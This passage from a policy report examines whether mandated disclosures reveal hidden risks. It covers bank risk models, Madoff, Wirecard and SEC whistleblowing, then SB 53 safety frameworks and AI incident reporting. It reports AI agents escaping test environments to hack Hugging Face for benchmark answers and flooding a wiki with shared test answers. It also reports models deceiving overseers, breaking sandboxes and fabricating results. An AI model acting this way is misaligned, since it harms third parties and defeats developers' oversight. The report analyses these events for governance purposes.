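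A bank can report lower risk without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected details of banks' methods and found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative options. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method also reported less risk but turned out to have more, so their choice of method did not simply reflect a safer business.

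Loans show the same pattern. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used the records of individual loans in Germany. Banks there moved in stages from standard capital charges to charges based on their own models, so the economists could compare loans under the two systems. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates, which means they missed 50 to 100 defaults in every 10,000 loans.

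The loans that banks made under their own models defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet the models estimated less risk for them, so banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which they would have had no obvious reason to do if they had believed their own estimates. The higher rates are therefore evidence that suggests the banks knew of more risk than they told the regulator. Behn and colleagues later added that banks with more to gain from under-reporting risk did more of it.

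Both studies needed many outcomes to compare with forecasts. Trading losses occur every day and loans default every year, but a developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe may never see an outcome that proves the estimate wrong. The evidence from interest rates suggests another approach, comparing what a company tells its regulator with how it behaves when its own money is at stake.

### Madoff: a correct warning that failed

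Harry Markopolos, a specialist in stock options, worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to match Bernard Madoff's remarkably steady returns. Markopolos tried to reproduce them, concluded that they were impossible and sent a warning to the SEC in 2000. A much longer version in 2005 listed about 30 warning signs, including that Madoff's stated strategy needed more options than existed in the market. Markopolos had no inside access and relied on arithmetic, public information and conversations with people in the industry.

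The SEC inspector general's 2009 report on the failure found that the SEC had conducted three examinations and two investigations in response to complaints and press articles, and that inexperienced staff had caught Madoff in contradictions but not followed them up. Above all, they never checked his trades against records from an independent third party. One request to the clearing house that would have held the securities would have shown that the trades never happened. Madoff gave investigators his clearing house account number in 2006 and expected them to discover the fraud within days.

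The examinations even helped Madoff, who mentioned them to hesitant investors as a sign that the business was sound. The fraud ended in December 2008, when investors asked to withdraw more money than he had and he confessed.

### Wirecard: a regulator that turned on the accusers

Wirecard, a payments company, was among the 30 largest listed companies in Germany. Short sellers and the *Financial Times* had already questioned its accounts for years by 2018, when Pav Gill, a lawyer in its Singapore office, looked into reports of forged contracts. Senior managers obstructed the inquiry, and Gill left the company. Gill's documents reached the newspaper, which began publishing its findings in January 2019.

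BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, suspected that journalists and short sellers were working together to push down Wirecard's share price. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* reporters and several short sellers. The suspicion had some basis, because short sellers profit from bad news. But BaFin treated the critics' motive as a reason to doubt their evidence, and the ban suggested to other investors that the accusations were false.

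That October the newspaper published more documents, which indicated that some of Wirecard's customers did not exist. Under pressure from investors, the company hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit, expecting it to end the argument. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the disputed revenue was real. Two months later Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, which had approved its accounts for about a decade, refused to sign the latest set because €1.9 billion supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines was missing. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

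According to the *Financial Times*, EY had for years accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof that the money existed, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held it. The SEC's examiners had made much the same mistake with Madoff. KPMG was checking particular accusations, so it knew which records mattered and could treat missing ones as a finding.

### What the SEC pays for

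Before the Madoff scandal, the SEC could reward only tips about insider trading. Congress created a much broader programme in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the programme's rules. People who voluntarily provide original information that leads to penalties above $1 million earn 10% to 30% of the money collected, the same threshold and share as in the later programme for car-industry whistleblowers. The awards come from a fund financed by penalties. Original information can include independent analysis, so an outsider like Markopolos could qualify today.

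The SEC pays more for important information and for help with the investigation. Employees don't have to report the problem inside the company first, but doing so can increase their award. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. When the maximum award would be no more than $5 million, the whistleblower normally gets the full 30%.

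The agency received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. In fiscal year 2026 it made 65 awards totaling more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Awards come years after the original tips, so the ratio of awards to tips in a single year doesn't show what share of tips were useful.

Some evidence suggests that such tips improve enforcement. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American cases with and without an employee whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in larger penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. This correlation may not be causal, because employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway.

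*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of money. It used appeal-court decisions that made rewards under the False Claims Act easier to win in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed more lawsuits. The government joined a larger proportion of them, and a larger proportion ended in a settlement. Both proportions should have fallen if the rewards had mainly attracted weak accusations.

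### False and opportunistic tips

Rewards could attract false accusations from people who want money or revenge. Dyck and colleagues checked for this by counting the shareholder suits they had screened out as frivolous. These made up 13 of the 30 suits in health care (43%), where rewards are most available, and 272 of the 471 suits elsewhere (58%). There is no sign in these figures that rewards had filled health care with baseless claims, but with only 30 health-care suits, the difference could be chance, and a weak shareholder suit is not the same as a false tip.

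People with bad motives can also provide accurate information. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares and then to sell what he knew to a short seller, a law firm and a newspaper. The study still credits him with exposing the fraud. A reward that depends on a successful case suits people like him, because it pays nothing unless the evidence holds up.

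The number of tips is a more serious problem. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal year 2025, and more than 14,000 the year before. The agency can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and barred five that year, according to SEC figures, but they can still send tips. If a first look at each tip took half an hour, the 15,000 from everyone else would take 7,500 hours, or about four full-time employees working for a year. An agency that collects hundreds of millions of dollars in penalties can afford that. Recognising a tip like Markopolos's among them takes longer and requires someone who understands options.

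The programme also depends on how many cases the SEC brings, because a tip earns a reward only if it leads to a penalty. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reported that the agency brought 22% fewer enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the total at 348. The SEC's leaders say that the number of cases is a poor measure of success, but employees deciding whether to risk their careers for a share of a penalty have reason to care how likely a penalty is.

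## Do safety frameworks and risk assessments reveal hidden risks?

California leaves large frontier developers to judge the dangers of their own models. A developer has a reason to play down a danger, because admitting it can delay a release while competitors go ahead with theirs. Some banks similarly understated their trading risk when they were short of capital.

### What California makes developers write

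SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes if so, and how it reviews the assessment and the precautions before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. Other subjects include outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model evades the company's oversight during internal use.

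The developer chooses its own answers. If it set its hacking threshold at the ability to black out a whole country, it could probably release a model that can black out a city and still comply with the law. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to weaken the framework.

The second document is the transparency report, which gives basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. A developer can put this information in its system card, the technical document commonly published with a new model. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to others for use. Giving an outside evaluator access to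 a model does not count, and a model used only inside the company needs no transparency report.

The third document is the confidential summary of risks from internal use, which large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need may read it. The state may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention these summaries. The duty also covers only "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking promises in its framework.

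When companies redact their public documents, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so readers can see that something is missing. But a company can also leave a result out of a summary without any sign of the omission in the document.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The think tank Brookings describes the act as an attempt to turn those voluntary commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce.

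The law requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework and bans false statements, including claims about whether it has followed that framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, then skips the tests for one release. Since 2026, that has been a violation of the law rather than just a broken promise. If the company also claims in its transparency report that the biologists did the tests, it has probably committed a second violation.

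A company that never mentioned biologists has done nothing wrong in either case. Each specific promise adds to a developer's legal exposure, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

Anthropic may be an example. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy as the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made. But just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the older policy because it defines levels of risk without tying any binding precautions to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the older policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That policy was not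 the company's framework under California law, so dropping the promise would not have breached the law's clause on compliance. The law's ban on false statements is broader and covers anything Anthropic tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) measured how much companies had committed to. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published since the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that others could check their judgement.

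Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which develops models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, which the researchers called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
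| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The researchers checked whether a commitment appeared on paper, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company is 18% safe. A careful company might do a great deal that it never wrote down. The researchers also accepted that low scores may be natural in a field far younger than aviation. A gap between a company's score and the peer ceiling is harder to explain away, because at least one AI company has already made each commitment counted in that ceiling.

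Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and tested instead for dangers on a fixed list, such as biological weapons and hacking. A developer can fully follow a framework like that and leave many risks unexamined. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and said they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an outsider can hardly prove that it broke the promise. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for companies' own planning than as a means of holding companies to account.

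The study appeared before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI has since written a new document for the law. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, still found the effectiveness of such frameworks uncertain.

### The missing loss-of-control assessments

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties under California law and the EU's code of practice. It covers four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defined three tiers of danger for loss of control.

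| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but not as well as human experts | Deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

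In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported the details in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards assigned the model a tier for any of the four risks or had a section matching any of them. The Midas Project emphasized loss of control most because in July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

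OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. It called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said the new one explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

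Both sides can cite the new framework. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". A lawyer could argue that OpenAI therefore never promised to give every model a tier. But OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, that it reviews the tiers for every category when it decides whether to accept a risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments at launch. These statements will make it hard for the company to explain why it published no loss-of-control assessment for three models in a row.

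SB 53 also strengthens the complaint. It requires large developers to summarise the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks, and it defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control. The definition does not cover manipulation, so the missing manipulation tiers are a weaker basis for a case.

OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get round controls in realistic workplace tests. But readers don't know either model's tier, so they learn only how the two compare.

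Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed loss of control and kept the result to itself, or had never made the assessment. OpenAI was withholding a risk if it had made the assessment and the result was bad, and had left the risk unexamined if it had never made one. The framework at least let anyone find the gap by comparing two public documents.

The official response has been indirect. On 30 September, *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, not the missing tiers. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about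 secure testing and robust monitoring, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

Courts may therefore test OpenAI's published safety claims after all, but even a prosecutor is having difficulty getting the records behind them. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

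### Earlier disputes over broken promises

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February 2026, when SB 53 was about six weeks old. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged later in the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

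OpenAI said its critics had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, this time for models used at large scale inside the company.

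Other companies have had similar disputes. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to models for writing code. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it. But because xAI had committed to a number, anyone could see without legal expertise that the model exceeded it.

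Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that its existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied. Asked again, it said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Google had not mentioned these evaluations before, and it did not say what they had measured.

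All of these cases come from the Midas Project, which exists to criticise AI companies, so its readings of the frameworks deserve as much suspicion as the companies' own. But Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model goes on sale.

### What the public learned about the Astra models

OpenAI has sometimes disclosed bad news before any law required it to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said its forthcoming Astra model had crossed a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The transparency report for Astra was not due until the model's release in September.

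The case shows a framework working roughly as its designers hoped. OpenAI set a threshold in advance, tested for it, found that the model had crossed it and told the public. But this was an easier case than most, because a warning that a model is very good at hacking also advertises its capability to customers, while news that a model deceives its own developer would not appeal to them.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (28 September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

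The public learned this from a newspaper report and an executive's comments. SB 53 did not require a transparency report, because OpenAI had not released the model. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally and assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, it would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary that nobody else could read. The law thus requires the least public information about the models that do worst in testing, if their developers act responsibly and don't release them. Other researchers might have learned a lot from the full results, for example by testing their own models for the same fault.

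### Risk reports and safety cases

Developers can organise the evidence about a model as a safety case or a risk report. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Its writer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A *risk report* gathers the significant evidence on both sides and need not conclude whether the risk is acceptable. It covers incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out.

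*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, argues that companies should publish risk reports. People who have to write a safety case start looking for reasons to call the model safe. The company would very likely carry on even if they couldn't show that the model was safe, so they are under pressure to make a weak argument look good. Experts also disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a reader who rejects the company's conclusion can still use the evidence in a risk report. Redwood also thinks it isn't enough to check that a company has followed its own policies, because those policies are so weak and vague.

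One counterargument is that the burden of proof belongs on the developer. A company can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it. Readers may take a risk report with little evidence of danger as permission to proceed, whereas they would see a company's failure to produce a convincing safety case as a reason to stop. Redwood Research accepts that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to take strong action. It suggests including the safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it. A reader commenting on the proposal doubted that a new label would make staff more willing to write about extreme dangers.

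Redwood proposes that outside experts with no financial ties to the company read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the redactions remove important evidence. Under SB 53, the company alone describes its redactions, and it has to publish only summaries.

Anthropic already publishes what it calls a risk report. It judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The evaluation group METR tentatively agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. In November, Anthropic gave a similar rating to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with deliberately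 weakened barriers. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier version, Mythos 5.

Some of that large improvement might come from the model behaving better because it suspected a test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic could not have exposed a masked risk by writing a more honest document, but readers who know about the suspicion can at least put less weight on the 3.1%.

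### Are self-written documents worth having?

Critics of SB 53 say that documents like these reveal only what a company chooses to reveal. The company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and writes its own summaries. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, described how this arrangement can distort judgement even at a company that takes safety seriously. Because a dangerous result could have forced a ruinous slowdown, the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

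Supporters reply that detailed rules written now might well be wrong, and the California Report on Frontier AI Policy made a similar argument. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that the law's flexibility is therefore a strength. Singer, Bateman and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need. In the meantime, each published claim gives outsiders something to check.

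The disputes of 2025 and 2026 back the supporters on one point. The Midas Project, a small non-profit with no special access, found apparent breaches at three of the leading developers by reading what they had published. But its findings were about broken promises and did not reveal hidden dangers. Months after its complaint about GPT-6 Astra, the public still did not know which loss-of-control tier the model belonged in. Medical researchers were in a similar position when they could tell from a register that a drug trial was missing but could not see its results. Someone with legal power has to demand the missing results. If a court counted one violation for each of the three OpenAI releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which is unlikely to persuade a large developer to publish something seriously damaging.

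Stronger enforcement would not help much where a framework commits a company to little. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Gallagher wants AI companies to be audited against rules they did not write, as companies already are in financial accounting.

In November 2026, California's government published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. If the standards included a test for loss of control, a developer could no longer avoid that test by calling its own tiers exploratory.

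## Does mandatory incident reporting reveal hidden incidents?

Safety frameworks and risk assessments contain a developer's opinions about what might go wrong. Developers have less room to interpret the evidence in their own favour when they report an incident, because it has already happened. California and the EU both required developers to report incidents in 2026. That year, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into other companies' systems and took over a stranger's website.

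The public learned of these events outside official reporting systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, traces public knowledge of them to independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into. Governments may hold confidential reports, so the official systems could be working better than they appear to.

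### What a Californian developer must report

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

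Under this definition, a developer would not have to report that spies had copied the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons until someone was hurt. The clause on catastrophic risk appears to cover only disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which a state government would learn about without a report. The definition would cover an agent that escaped its developer's control and wiped a hospital's medication records if a patient then died from the wrong drug, but not one that wiped only the billing records.

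Only the clause on deception covers near misses. If a model working as a programmer switches off the log of its own actions and tells the engineers that the log is running, the developer may have to report it even though nobody is hurt. But the developer must first decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it could easily conclude that a single incident like this does not.

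The July 2025 draft of California's bill used a wider definition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It covered deception of any severity, loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and any unauthorised access to weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. By September, legislators had narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The committee noted that some categories now applied only to incidents that "actually result in harm". Illinois uses much the same four categories as California's final version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

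### Deadlines and readers

The laws differ in how long a developer has to report an incident and when that period starts. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois rule. For New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's memo describing the deadline agreed with the legislature.

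| | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| **New York** | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | Department of Financial Services |
| **Illinois** | 72 hours | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
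| **EU code of practice** | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California and Illinois also require a warning to the police or another suitable public safety authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

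When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many hours it allows. Under the rule in Hochul's memo, a company could spend three weeks deciding whether an event was a critical safety incident and still report on time. In Illinois, the 72 hours would begin once the company had enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident had occurred, even if its lawyers were still debating the question.

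In California, an incident report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's form will cover the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Neither list includes the cause of the incident or the agent's logs. A developer that learns more later may amend its California report but doesn't have to.

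Few people will read an incident report filed in California. Developers and members of the public file reports confidentially through a state portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. State officials may pass a report to other parts of government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not expressly allow them to share it with other AI developers, whose models may have the same fault. California had not yet published its first annual summary in December 2026, so the public could not tell how many reports, if any, the state had received.

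### Four incidents of 2026

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who made it public | Delay from first misbehaviour | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI | About 12 days | Not in California, officials said; OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, May to June | A wiki moderator | Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, and Reuters | About 15 weeks | No clear duty in California or under the EU code |
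| Anthropic models break into three companies during tests | Not stated | Anthropic | Not stated | No general federal duty; no duty in California unless the harm or deception met its definition |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic, in October | Up to five months | No clear duty |

In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) mention the three intrusions but do not say who noticed them or when. They found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model before it causes concrete harm. Other American laws require disclosure of particular consequences. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes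 certain personal data. Those rules mostly concern the company whose systems or data were breached, so they are a poor fit when a developer's own agent is the intruder.

According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the visa case began when a practice copy of a government form failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the 20 incomplete applications and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

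Anthropic also disclosed that in July a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so a shorter legal deadline would have saved a week or two at best. A duty to report what a company has discovered does not cover incidents it has not noticed, and it gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report.

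### The breach of Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later reported that its models had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

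At least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then treated the breach as an ordinary security incident and says it disclosed it publicly the next day. *Fortune* had reported the disclosure by 21 July.

OpenAI lost control of frontier models, which then attacked another company, but California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The incident shows how high that threshold is, as Pho (2026) emphasised in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. There were no reported injuries, and nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights. Only the clause on deception might have applied. The state would have had a much stronger case for a report under the July 2025 draft, because it counted a loss of control that damaged property or caused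 financial loss.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The code of practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it suits this kind of event better. But the notification did not reveal a hidden incident, because Hugging Face and the FBI were already investigating. GovAI adds that the EU system does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI separately agreed to let METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, assess its models' behaviour.

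Hugging Face runs a large platform and noticed the intruder. If the agents had chosen a small firm with no security staff, OpenAI might have been the only party able to work out what had happened. OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident to California under the state's reading of SB 53.

### The wiki incident

DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents started writing to it on 24 May. They left about 17,000 posts there and about 1,000 on other sites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and shared answers to test questions with each other.

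A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the posts. On 21 June, the site started receiving visits from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco that looked like a person browsing. The editing stopped the next day. This suggests that someone at OpenAI had found out by then, though it does not show who or how much they understood.

The incident became public on 4 September. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on them. Reuters also covered the story, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Satter, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt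 with the fallout from Hugging Face.

The company said it had treated misalignment mainly as a research question and usually discussed it in system cards and other technical publications. It saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already described, including in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. Its staff may well have thought of it that way, but a reader of those notes could not have known that the agents had overrun a real website, and neither could the people who ran the site.

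Reporting rules gave OpenAI little reason to disclose the wiki incident. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. Nobody had been injured, and OpenAI could have argued under California's law that sharing test answers did not materially raise catastrophic risk.

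In theory, the moderator could have reported the incident to California, since SB 53 lets any member of the public file a report. But the moderator, a volunteer in Germany, would first have had to guess that the posts came from a Californian company's models and then find the reporting form. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

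The researchers succeeded because the agents left evidence on a public site with an edit history. In three of the four incidents in the table, the agents are known to have left traces that outsiders could find, and in the fourth they entered other companies' systems. Similar behaviour confined to a developer's own computers would be much harder to discover.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 suggests that there are many hidden incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The report describes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, while others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Not all of these incidents were necessarily dangerous, since an agent that invents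 a test result may threaten nobody. The figure of 44 is also a minimum, because METR could include only the incidents that it or the companies had found.

### The aftermath

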